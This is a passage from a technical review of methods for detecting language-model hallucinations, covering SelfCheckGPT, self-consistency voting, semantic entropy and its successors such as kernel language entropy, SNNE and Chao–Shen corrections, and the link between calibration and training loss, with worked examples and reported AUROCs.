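| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 5 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Word overlap | 5 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Stated confidence | 0 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Perplexity beat all three sampling methods on three of the four models. Li and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets, and perplexity beat each version of SelfCheckGPT on six. Resampling is therefore most useful when the provider withholds token probabilities. Even then, its advantage over stated confidence almost disappeared on the Qwen models.

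Performance varied widely between tasks. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the NLI version had AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.92 on the four smaller models. On TheoremQA, which asks for solutions based on scientific theorems, its AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.56. On the same TheoremQA samples, the BERTScore version reached 0.59 to 0.74. The samples evidently contained some information about errors that the NLI classifier missed, perhaps because it was trained on ordinary sentences rather than derivations.

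Li and colleagues only partly retested the 2023 method. They used five samples instead of 20, scored whole answers and left out the prompt version, which had done best. Their weakest results may also be overstated. They report no AUROC below 0.5, although with so many scores near chance, some should fall slightly below it. They describe a common rule for choosing the direction of each score. If the rule uses the labels, it can turn an AUROC of 0.45 into 0.55, which a user without labels couldn't do.

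Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested the n-gram version of SelfCheckGPT on questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. It did worse than classifiers trained on the models' internal activations, but those classifiers learned from labelled examples, and the n-gram version was not the strongest in the original SelfCheckGPT tests. Its performance was more stable across languages than the models' accuracy. On questions about capitals, moving from English to Bengali changed accuracy about six times as much as it changed the AUROC. The paper's description of the n-gram score contradicts its formula on whether a higher score means higher risk, so its exact results need some caution.

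Agreement among samples may also be a less reliable sign in long answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that once a model has written one false claim, it builds further false claims on it while showing little uncertainty. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower on these follow-on errors than on the first error. He extends the argument to SelfCheckGPT but did not test it. SelfCheckGPT may be less exposed, because each of its samples starts again from the original question. If a model writing a biography invents a university and then a professor there, nothing in the question would lead a new sample to repeat the university.

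### How many samples

A small sample gives a rough estimate. If a model says Canberra with probability 0.6, the share of Canberra among N answers has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{N}}$$

which is 0.22 for five answers, 0.15 for ten and 0.11 for twenty. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

Small samples can also hide a model's uncertainty. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.8, all five of five samples will be that answer 33% of the time, compared with 11% for ten samples and about 1% for twenty. A detector that uses five samples will therefore often give a perfect agreement score to a question that the model answers differently one time in five.

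Ranking many answers takes less precision than measuring the uncertainty about one. Manakul and colleagues found that SelfCheckGPT improved with more samples, but each additional sample helped less. For the prompt version, the correlation with human passage scores rose from 0.765 with four samples to 0.783 with twenty. Each passage score averages about eight sentences, which removes some of the noise. A short answer gives only one comparison per sample, so it may need more samples. The n-gram version needed the most samples before its performance levelled off, because it has to estimate word frequencies from them.

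### How temperature changes the score

Temperature changes the agreement score even when the model and the question stay the same. Suppose the model chooses between three cities with a single token, and their probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table also includes a second made-up question, where the most likely answer again has probability 0.6 but forty other answers have 0.01 each.

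| Temperature | Canberra | Chance that two answers agree on the capital | Favourite answer to the second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 2.0 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

The second question looks safer than the one about Australia at temperature 0.5, but much riskier at temperature 2. Temperature can therefore change not only the size of a detector's scores but also how it ranks questions, and so its AUROC. At very low temperatures, nearly all samples agree, so the score carries almost no information. At very high temperatures, a model starts to produce unlikely words even on questions it answers correctly at lower temperatures.

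Other sampling settings also affect agreement. Li and colleagues used temperature 1 with a *top-p* of 0.9, which limits each draw to the most probable tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. In the Australian example, this would remove Melbourne. *HalluScan* uses temperature 0.7 and Manakul and colleagues used 1, so agreement scores from the three studies are not directly comparable. A cut-off for agreement scores may also stop working if a provider changes its default settings.

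Rewording the question can vary the answers without relying on temperature. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) distinguishes answer-based methods, which repeat one question under varied sampling settings, from question-based methods, which compare the answers given to different paraphrases. Paraphrasing can expose an answer that depends on the wording, but a paraphrase that slightly changes the meaning can create disagreement that doesn't reflect uncertainty in the model.

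### What the extra answers cost

Sampling five extra answers means generating six for every one the user sees. Li and colleagues measured the added time for up to 100 questions from each of four datasets, using Llama 3.2 3B on one graphics processor. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds on average, and the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT took 441. Only about 5 of those 441 seconds were spent comparing the texts, and most of the rest went to generation. Average AUROCs on these datasets were almost the same, at 0.773 for perplexity and 0.770 for the NLI version.

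The times depend on the hardware and on how the software reuses earlier results. One method in the same comparison took only 5.1 seconds despite needing the same five extra answers, which suggests that the time spent generating them wasn't counted. The number of extra tokens, which averaged 224 per question, is a more consistent measure. It would be far higher for a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer. Generating the answers in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

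Using a language model to compare answers takes a lot of computation. The passages in the SelfCheckGPT dataset have about eight sentences each, so checking every sentence against 20 samples takes about 160 model calls per passage. The NLI version makes the same number of comparisons with a much smaller model, and Manakul and colleagues suggest it as the most practical choice.

### Choosing an answer and judging it

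Developers also use repeated sampling to improve the answer itself. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem and kept the most frequent final answer, a method they called *self-consistency*. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Five or ten samples usually brought most of the gain. Changes in temperature made little difference to the accuracy of the vote, but they may still affect hallucination detection.

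In one example from Wang and colleagues, Henry stops 20 miles into a 60-mile bike trip and again 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding gave the distance between the stops as 40 miles because the solution did not subtract the last 15. Two sampled solutions used different reasoning to reach the correct answer of 25. Wang and colleagues reason that correct solutions tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do.

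Weighting each vote by the solution's length-normalised probability gave almost the same accuracy, 74.1%, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its solutions. Counting final answers gave information about correctness that the average token probability did not.

Voting picks an answer, but detection has to estimate whether that answer is right, and the majority's share of the samples is not the probability that it is. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.6 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.4. A single sample is right 60% of the time, the majority of five samples 68% and the majority of 41 samples about 90%, but the majority share stays close to 0.6 however many samples the developer adds. If the two probabilities are reversed, the majority of 41 is wrong about 90% of the time, and the share is still close to 0.6.

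The share of samples that agree can't show whether the favoured answer to a single question is right. It is useful only if, across many questions, strongly favoured answers are right more often than weakly favoured ones. Wang and colleagues found that on GSM8K, the share of solutions that agreed with the most common answer was highly correlated with accuracy. They suggest treating low agreement as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer.

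A system can return the majority answer and also flag it when the majority is small. Voting corrects many errors on questions the model usually answers correctly, but leaves errors on questions where its most common answer is wrong. Because this changes the mix of errors, an AUROC measured on single answers may not hold for majority answers, so a developer who adds voting needs to measure the detector again on those.

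## Semantic entropy: measuring disagreement in meaning

Answers in full sentences are hard to compare by their wording, so *semantic entropy* first sorts the sampled answers into *semantic clusters*, groups of answers with the same meaning. It then computes the entropy over the clusters instead of over the word strings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the method in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues revised it and tested it more widely in 2024.

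### The algorithm

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several complete answers to the same question.
2. Sort the answers into clusters by meaning.
3. Estimate the probability of each cluster.
4. Compute the entropy of these probabilities.

Two answers belong in the same cluster if each entails the other. A small entailment model or a general-purpose language model checks this. It needs the question as well as the two answers, because "Canberra" on its own isn't a statement and entails nothing. As answers to "What is the capital of Australia?", "Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" entail each other.

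The sorting is *greedy*, meaning that it goes through the answers once and never revises an earlier decision. The first answer starts a cluster. Each later answer joins a cluster if it matches that cluster's first member, and starts a new cluster if it matches none. Comparing an answer with one member of each cluster is enough in principle, because if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C.

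Suppose the model phrases each of the ten earlier answers about Australia differently. "Canberra" starts the first cluster, and "Australia's capital is Canberra" joins it. "It's Sydney" doesn't match, so it starts a second cluster. After all ten answers, the clusters contain six answers for Canberra, three for Sydney and one for Melbourne. The entropy of these shares is 0.90 in natural units (*nats*). Entropy calculated over wordings would be 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, because all ten strings differ. The exponential of an entropy gives the number of equally likely options that would produce it, so the two values correspond to about 2.5 cities and ten wordings.

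If all ten answers name Sydney, they form one cluster and the semantic entropy is 0, the lowest possible risk score.

Sorting ten answers by meaning takes 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison requires an entailment check in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, an entailment model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the checks took little computation compared with generating the answers. In a blog post about their 2024 paper, Farquhar and colleagues estimate that the whole method takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. They write that about five samples are plenty, although they used ten in their main experiments.

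### Estimating the probability of a meaning

The *discrete* estimator needs only the generated text. If cluster $i$ contains $n_i$ of the $M$ sampled answers, its probability is simply its share of the answers:

$$\text{DSE} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{n_i}{M}\ln\frac{n_i}{M}$$

where $k$ is the number of clusters. This is the version that gives 0.90 for the Australian example.

The other estimator weights each answer by the probability that the model gave it. Let $\tilde P(s)$ be the length-normalised probability of answer $s$, the exponential of its mean token log-probability. Then

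$$\hat P(C_i) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} \tilde P(s)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{s \in C_j} \tilde P(s)}, \qquad \text{SE} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \hat P(C_i)\ln \hat P(C_i)$$

The division makes the cluster probabilities sum to one, which length-normalised values don't do on their own.

Farquhar and colleagues found that the two estimators performed about equally well. Length normalisation probably explains part of this. If one twenty-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.5 and another has 0.01, their length-normalised values are 0.97 and 0.79, so a ratio of 50 shrinks to about 1.2. With weights this similar, the weighted estimator gives nearly the same result as counting answers.

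Short answers keep more of the difference, so the estimator's treatment of repeated strings matters more. Suppose the three city names are single tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the ten samples contain them six times, three times and once. Counting each distinct string once gives the correct entropy of 0.90. Adding a string's probability every time it appears gives Canberra a weight of 6 × 0.6 and Melbourne a weight of 1 × 0.1. The entropy then falls to 0.59, because each answer is weighted by both its probability and its frequency in the samples. Some later descriptions of the estimator sum over samples in this way, including the one in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025).

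The original 2023 estimator was different again. As Kuhn and colleagues print it, it averages the negative log-probabilities of the clusters:

$$\text{SE}_{2023} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln P(C_i)$$

This gives Melbourne as much influence as Canberra and produces 1.34 in the example. Farquhar and colleagues report much better results after switching to weighting by probability. They also write that the two estimators should have the same expected value, which is true if the average is taken over the sampled answers, so that frequent meanings count more often, but not if it is taken over the clusters.

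The weighted estimator also depends on how reliable the answer probabilities are. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) use mathematics from quantum physics to estimate how much a small disturbance would change each probability. They adjust the unstable ones towards greater uncertainty before computing entropy. They report consistent improvements over earlier methods in 116 experiments on eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The correction doesn't apply to the discrete estimator, which doesn't use these probabilities.

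### The first tests

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of base models from Meta, on about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and CoQA. The models were given a passage to read with the CoQA questions but no supporting text for TriviaQA. For the largest model they tested, which had 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA.

As the method assumes, the samples formed more clusters when the model's answer was wrong. On TriviaQA, ten samples formed an average of 3.89 clusters when the answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. On CoQA, the averages were 1.77 and 1.27. The number of clusters alone had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, close to that of semantic entropy, but only 0.66 on CoQA. Most CoQA questions produced one or two clusters, so the count leaves many ties that the cluster probabilities can break.

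A sampling temperature of 0.5 worked best in these tests, balancing variety and accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues later found token-handling bugs in the 2023 code that had made its results much worse than they should have been, so the exact values are mainly of historical interest.

### The 2024 experiments

For the larger test, Farquhar and colleagues used six instruction-tuned models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. They took 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (biology and medicine), NQ-Open (real Google queries) and SVAMP (mathematical word problems). They removed the supporting passages that some datasets provide, because the models made too few errors with them.

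Each model answered every question in full sentences, ten times at temperature 1 and once at temperature 0.1. The answer at temperature 0.1 was treated as the model's best attempt. GPT-3.5 judged which samples entailed each other, and GPT-4 judged whether the best attempt agreed with the reference answer. The table shows the mean AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Sampled answers | Labelled examples | Mean AUROC |
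|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | none | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 10 | up to 20, in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 10 | none | 0.691 |
| Classifier on the final hidden state | none | 400 | 0.687 |

Naive entropy used the same samples and length-normalised probabilities as semantic entropy, so the gap of 0.10 between them shows how much clustering helped. Semantic entropy's results were also stable, averaging between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes.

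The comparison with the classifier, a logistic-regression probe, is harder to interpret. The probe did worse still when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy needs no training data, which helps when a system receives unfamiliar questions. But the probe was simple, using one hidden state and few examples, so its score is not an upper bound on how well a classifier could do with hidden states.

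Farquhar and colleagues also suggest that confabulations make up a main category of errors. They infer this because semantic entropy did better than a classifier, even though it detects only answers that vary and a classifier can learn to recognise any kind of error. The inference is weak, because the classifier may have learned little about any kind of error from 400 examples. Counting how many wrong answers change when the model answers again would test it directly.

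Semantic entropy also used a second model, GPT-3.5, to judge the meanings of the answers, while the other three scores came entirely from the model under test. This is a reasonable way to build a detector, but the result depends on how well GPT-3.5 judges meaning.

### Retests with other judges and newer models

In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ran semantic entropy on the same five datasets with DeBERTa as the entailment judge. On Llama 2 70B Chat, semantic entropy's AUROC averaged 0.70, against 0.77 for P(True), which did better on four of the five datasets. On Falcon 40B Instruct, the two were nearly equal, at 0.75 for semantic entropy and 0.74 for P(True). Semantic entropy's large lead over P(True) in the other 2024 experiments therefore does not hold for every setup. The entailment judge may not explain the whole difference, because Nikitin and colleagues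 also used a different model to decide which answers were correct.

Nguyen and colleagues also used DeBERTa, but asked for the briefest possible answers. They tested two Llama 2 models and four models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3-mini, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral Nemo. Semantic entropy's average scores over five question datasets were between 0.78 and 0.82, about as high as in the original experiments. It scored higher than P(True) on all six models.

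However, semantic entropy's lead over naive entropy was smaller, ranging from zero on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.06 on Llama 2 7B and Phi-3-mini, compared with 0.10 in the 2024 experiments. This is probably because an answer of two to five words can't be phrased in many different ways, so clustering has less noise to remove. Asking for brief answers may therefore achieve part of what semantic entropy does, without the entailment checks.

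*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 3 12B, from 2025, and four models from 2024 with about 4 to 9 billion parameters. It found that the discrete estimator underestimates semantic entropy when it uses only ten samples, and that semantic entropy was not the best way to rank answers by risk. All of these models are small compared with the leading commercial models of 2026, and none of these retests measures how well the method works on those.

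### Applying the method to paragraphs

Semantic entropy is best suited to answers that make a single claim, but a biography makes many. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the next sentence may describe the person's family in one sample and their profession in another. This difference reflects uncertainty about which fact to mention next, not about the facts themselves.

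Farquhar and colleagues therefore turned each claim back into questions. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, then scored them as follows:

1. A language model splits the biography into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
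4. The method computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers and the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the risk score of the claim.

For the claim "She was born in Ohio in 1921", one question might be "Where was she born?" If the new answers are "Ohio", "Ohio" and "Iowa", three of the four texts, counting the original claim, agree and the entropy is 0.56. If all four name different places, the entropy is 1.39, the maximum. Including the original claim prevents a low score when the new answers agree with one another but contradict the biography.

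This example also shows why the strict clustering rule causes problems here. The claim implies "Ohio", but "Ohio" doesn't imply that she was born in 1921, so the rule would put the two in different clusters. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues grouped two texts together if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. They also set the entropy to its maximum when more than half of the answers to a question contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not provided", so the model's refusal to confirm its own claim counted against the claim.

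The researchers found that 45 of the 150 claims in the biographies were false. Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than both asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true and a version of P(True) that estimated the probability from ten yes-or-no answers. Its advantage was clearest when the system rejected only a few claims. Once it rejected the riskiest 20%, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True).

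The test was small, and all the text came from one 2023 version of GPT-4. Farquhar and colleagues identify the main source of errors as the question-writing step, where some questions missed the point of the claim. The procedure is also laborious, since each claim requires six questions with three new answers each. That makes 18 answers per claim, or about 130 for an average biography in this dataset.

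### How clustering goes wrong

A clustering error changes the score even if the model's answers stay the same. Splitting one meaning into two clusters raises the entropy and can cause a false alarm. Merging two meanings into one cluster lowers the entropy and can hide a wrong answer.

Farquhar and colleagues give an example of a harmful split. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B Chat sometimes answered "in 1998" and sometimes "on 1 October 1998". The full date implies the year, but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in separate clusters. Semantic entropy flagged the answer as a confabulation, while naive entropy did not. Whether the two answers should count as the same depends on what the user needs. Someone writing a short history of television may need only the year, but a lawyer checking a contract may need the day.

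The system made the opposite error on the question "Encephalitis is an inflammation of what?" Farquhar and colleagues found that it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as having the same meaning. The two terms are close enough in many conversations but not for this question, because the central nervous system also includes the spinal cord. The researchers recommend that developers check examples from their own application before relying on the method.

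Kuhn and colleagues checked DeBERTa's judgements against 300 hand-labelled examples and found them 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% accurate on CoQA. These are good results for a single comparison, but each question needs several. If ten answers all mean the same thing and each of the nine comparisons is independently right 92.7% of the time, the chance that all nine are right is about 51%. Real errors probably concentrate on difficult questions, so the share of questions clustered without error may be higher.

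Li and Du (2026) point out in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that the order of the samples can also matter. Suppose three answers are "in 1998", "on 1 October 1998" and "on 5 November 1998", and the method uses the relaxed rule from the biography test. If "in 1998" comes first, both dates match it and all three answers form one cluster, with an entropy of 0. If "on 1 October 1998" comes first, the November date contradicts it and starts a second cluster, and the entropy is 0.64. The relaxed rule fixes the BSkyB example, but the clustering relies on the assumption that two answers that match a third also match each other, and under this rule they may not.

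### Graded similarity instead of clusters

Hard clusters also discard information about how much the answers differ. "Granny Smith" and "apple" are in different clusters, and so are "house" and "apple", although "Granny Smith" is much closer in meaning to "apple" than "house" is. Nikitin and colleagues designed *kernel language entropy* to measure these differences by degree.

Their method treats the sampled answers as points in a network and gives every pair a link. An entailment model checks the pair in both directions. Each direction adds 1 to the strength of the link if the first answer implies the second, 0.5 if the relationship is neutral and 0 if the answers contradict each other. The method then computes a *heat kernel* from the network:

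$$K = e^{-tL}$$

Here $L$ is a matrix that describes the links (the graph Laplacian), and $t$ is a setting. The name comes from physics. If someone heated one point, $K$ would describe how much of the heat had reached every other point after time $t$, with more heat flowing along stronger links. After rescaling $K$ so that its diagonal entries sum to one, the method computes the ordinary entropy of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which physicists call the *von Neumann entropy*:

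$$\text{KLE} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

The table works this out for two answers with $t = 0.5$ and compares it with discrete semantic entropy under the strict rule.

| Relationship between the two answers | Link strength | Kernel language entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contradict each other | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Neither implies nor contradicts the other | 1 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
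| One implies the other | 1.5 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| They mean the same | 2 | 0.37 | 0 |

The year and the full date from the BSkyB example fall in the third row, so their disagreement now counts for less than a contradiction. The value for two answers with the same meaning is not zero and changes with $t$, so it is useful only for comparing questions at the same $t$. Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their method, given a suitable choice of kernel.

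They compared the methods on 60 combinations of 12 models and five datasets. The heat-kernel version won more of these comparisons than semantic entropy, P(True) or a classifier on hidden states. On the two largest models, it averaged 0.79, while semantic entropy averaged 0.70 on Llama 2 70B Chat and 0.75 on Falcon 40B Instruct. P(True) was the best of the older methods on Llama 2 70B Chat, and the heat-kernel version beat it by only about 0.03.

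In later tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the same version never had a higher average AUROC than discrete semantic entropy on the question datasets. A second version, which combines the heat kernel with the cluster probabilities, scored 0.01 higher than semantic entropy on every model. Both versions beat semantic entropy clearly on summaries by Phi-3-mini and slightly on its translations. The benefit of the kernel therefore seems to depend on the task, and perhaps also on the models, the prompts or how answers are checked.

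The two groups also disagree about how much computation the kernel calculation needs. The number of operations is proportional to the cube of the number of answers, which Nguyen and colleagues consider impractical on a large scale. But ten answers require on the order of a thousand operations, and Nikitin and colleagues are right that this is negligible next to running a language model.

Li and Du also replace hard clusters, by letting each answer belong partly to several clusters, so the result no longer depends on the order of the samples. They report more stable scores when there are few samples and entailment judgements are unreliable. However, their method computes the memberships from eigenvectors, and an eigenvector remains valid if all its signs are reversed. Two correct computations could therefore assign different memberships, unless the software fixes the signs by some convention.

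### Comparing each answer with its neighbours

Longer answers also cause a problem for clustering. If each of ten answers differs from the others in some detail, each gets its own cluster, and discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 whether the answers nearly agree or have nothing in common. Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3-mini wrote answers of 4 to 5 words on average, compared with 2.3 for Llama 2 7B. On SQuAD, the number of clusters rose with answer length (rank correlation 0.83).

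Their method, *semantic nearest neighbour entropy* (SNNE), skips clustering and compares every answer with every other:

$$\text{SNNE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(\frac{f(a_i, a_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

The function $f$ measures the similarity of two answers, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. For each answer, the exponential gives more weight to the answers most similar to it than a plain average would, so one strange sample has less effect on the score. For ten answers, with $\tau = 1$ and similarities between 0 and 1, the score is −2.46 if the answers have nothing in common, −2.87 if every pair has a similarity of 0.5, and −3.30 if they are identical. A higher score means more disagreement, even though the values are negative. If each answer had its own cluster in the first two cases, discrete semantic entropy would be 2.30 in both.

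The table shows the average AUROCs over five question datasets. The discrete and weighted versions of semantic entropy had the same averages to two decimal places.

| Model | Naive entropy | Semantic entropy | Number of clusters | Heat kernel | SNNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
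| Phi-3-mini | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

SNNE improved on semantic entropy by 0.01 to 0.04, and the gain was larger for summaries. Nguyen and colleagues measured the gain for summaries with the prediction rejection ratio, which compares the benefit of refusing the outputs a method rates riskiest with the benefit of refusing the worst outputs. Random refusals score 0 and perfect ones score 1. For Phi-3-mini, with summary quality measured using embeddings, SNNE scored 0.64, naive entropy 0.43 and semantic entropy 0.36.

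The similarity function behind these results is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Nguyen and colleagues also tried entailment scores and sentence embeddings for summaries and translations, and neither beat ROUGE-L. Surprisingly, then, a fix for semantic entropy works best by comparing words. On questions, this may be because the answers are short, and two different city names share no words. But full sentences that differ only in the name share most of their words, so the ROUGE-L version of SNNE could give misleadingly low scores to a model that answers in full sentences.

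Counting the clusters scored within 0.01 of semantic entropy on every model. On these datasets, also measuring how the answers were distributed among the meanings added almost nothing.

### Meanings that ten samples miss

Discrete semantic entropy treats the meanings in the sample as the only ones the model could produce. A sample of ten answers often misses some meanings, so the estimate tends to be too low. The estimate also can't exceed 2.30 (ln 10), even if the model would give answers with a hundred different meanings.

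Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a small catch. If many species appear only once in the catch, there are probably others that they haven't found. The *Good–Turing* estimate puts this into a formula. If $f_1$ of the $n$ answers have a meaning that no other answer shares, then the meanings in the sample account for a share of the model's total probability of about

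$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

In the Australian example, Melbourne is the only city that appears exactly once, so the estimate is 0.9. About a tenth of the probability may belong to cities that the sample missed.

McCabe and colleagues adapt a correction that ecologists already use, the Chao–Shen estimator:

$$\hat H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\hat C \hat p_i \ln(\hat C \hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C \hat p_i)^n}$$

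The correction first reduces the observed shares $\hat p_i$ from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. It then divides each term in the entropy sum by the chance that ten samples would include that meaning at least once. This gives more weight to rare meanings that did appear, to account for similarly rare ones that didn't. The corrected entropy is 1.06, up from 0.90.

The Good–Turing formula fails when all the answers differ, because the estimated coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate, which derives the number of meanings from the entailment probabilities between all pairs of answers. Their hybrid method uses the higher of the two estimates, or the second alone when all the answers differ.

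To do this, they estimate the number of meanings by dividing $k$ by the coverage $\hat C$, which gives 3.3 cities in the example. This treats the share of probability that the sample covers as the share of meanings it covers. The two are equal if all meanings are equally likely, but a model may have dozens of rare answers that together hold a tenth of the probability, so the true number of meanings can be much higher than the estimate.

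The true entropy of a model's answers is unknown, so McCabe and colleagues used the weighted estimator with 100 samples as a reference and measured how far each ten-sample estimate was from it. The hybrid method had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of five models and four datasets. The correction mattered most on BioASQ, where the mean squared error for Gemma 3 12B fell from 1.79 to 0.69. This means the typical error fell from 1.3 nats to 0.8, which is still large. On HotpotQA, the same model's mean squared error was already small and fell from 0.09 to 0.06.

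A more accurate estimate of entropy doesn't necessarily detect hallucinations better, because the AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. McCabe and colleagues ranked ten methods by how often each had a higher AUROC than the others, and the corrected entropy did better than the other versions of semantic entropy. But two estimates of the number of meanings, including their own, beat all but one of the other methods that use only generated text. SNNE, which had led the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, came sixth.

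Corrections of this kind help little when all the samples have the same meaning, which can happen by chance even if the model sometimes gives another answer. In that case, no meaning appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is 1 and the Chao–Shen entropy remains 0.

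## When confidence matches accuracy, before and after RLHF

Every score described so far works only if a model's answers are less probable, or more varied, when they are wrong. Pretraining doesn't check facts, but the way it scores a model's predictions helps explain why this should happen.

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to lower its average *cross-entropy loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text people actually wrote. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to each of many questions, but the text gives that answer only 60% of the time. If all other answers are grouped together, the average loss is 0.696. Lowering the model's probability for the favoured answer to 60% would cut the loss to 0.673, the minimum. Pretraining therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. Where the text usually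 gives right answers, those frequencies also show how often the model's answers are right.

### Confidence in a meaning

The argument is simple when an answer is one token, but an answer in free text can have many wordings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), a group at Apple, extend it to meanings. They use a function $B$ that sorts every possible answer to a question $x$ into one of a finite number of classes. If the classes are meanings, "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into the same one. The probability of class $k$ is the total probability of all the answers $s$ in it:

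$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{s\,:\,B_x(s)=k} p(s \mid x)$$

The model's *semantic confidence* $c(x)$ is the probability of its most likely class, $k^*$. Researchers estimate it by sampling answers and taking the majority share, as before. If six of ten sampled answers are Canberra, the estimated confidence is 0.6.

The model is calibrated in this sense if, among all questions with confidence $c$, the top class is right a share $c$ of the time:

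$$P\big(B_x(y) = k^* \mid c(x) = c\big) = c$$

where $y$ is the reference answer. This is a claim about many questions together, not about any single answer.

If a model's confidence is calibrated and varies between questions, it always ranks answers better than chance. For example, if a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half, the AUROC is 0.81, because most right answers come from the first half and most wrong ones from the second. With confidences of 0.6 and 0.5, the AUROC is only 0.55. How well majority share detects errors in a calibrated model therefore depends on how much the model's confidence varies between questions.

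### The theorem

Nakkiran and colleagues' main theorem links this kind of calibration to the training loss. It considers a simple way of changing a model, which is to raise or lower the probability of every answer in the top class by a common factor. The factor may depend only on the model's confidence. In symbols, $\tau$ is any function that turns a confidence into a number between −1 and 1, and the changed model is

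$$p_\tau(s \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} p(s \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c(x))} & \text{if } s \text{ is in the top class} \\ p(s \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

One such change would be "whenever the confidence is 0.7, reduce it to 0.6". The theorem is that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no change of this kind lowers its average loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p(y \mid x)\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p_\tau(y \mid x)\right] \quad \text{for every } \tau$$

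A short calculation shows why. Take all the questions with confidence $c$ and let $a$ be the model's accuracy on them. Reweighting the top class by $e^\tau$ changes the average loss on these questions by

$$\Delta(\tau) = \ln(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - a\tau$$

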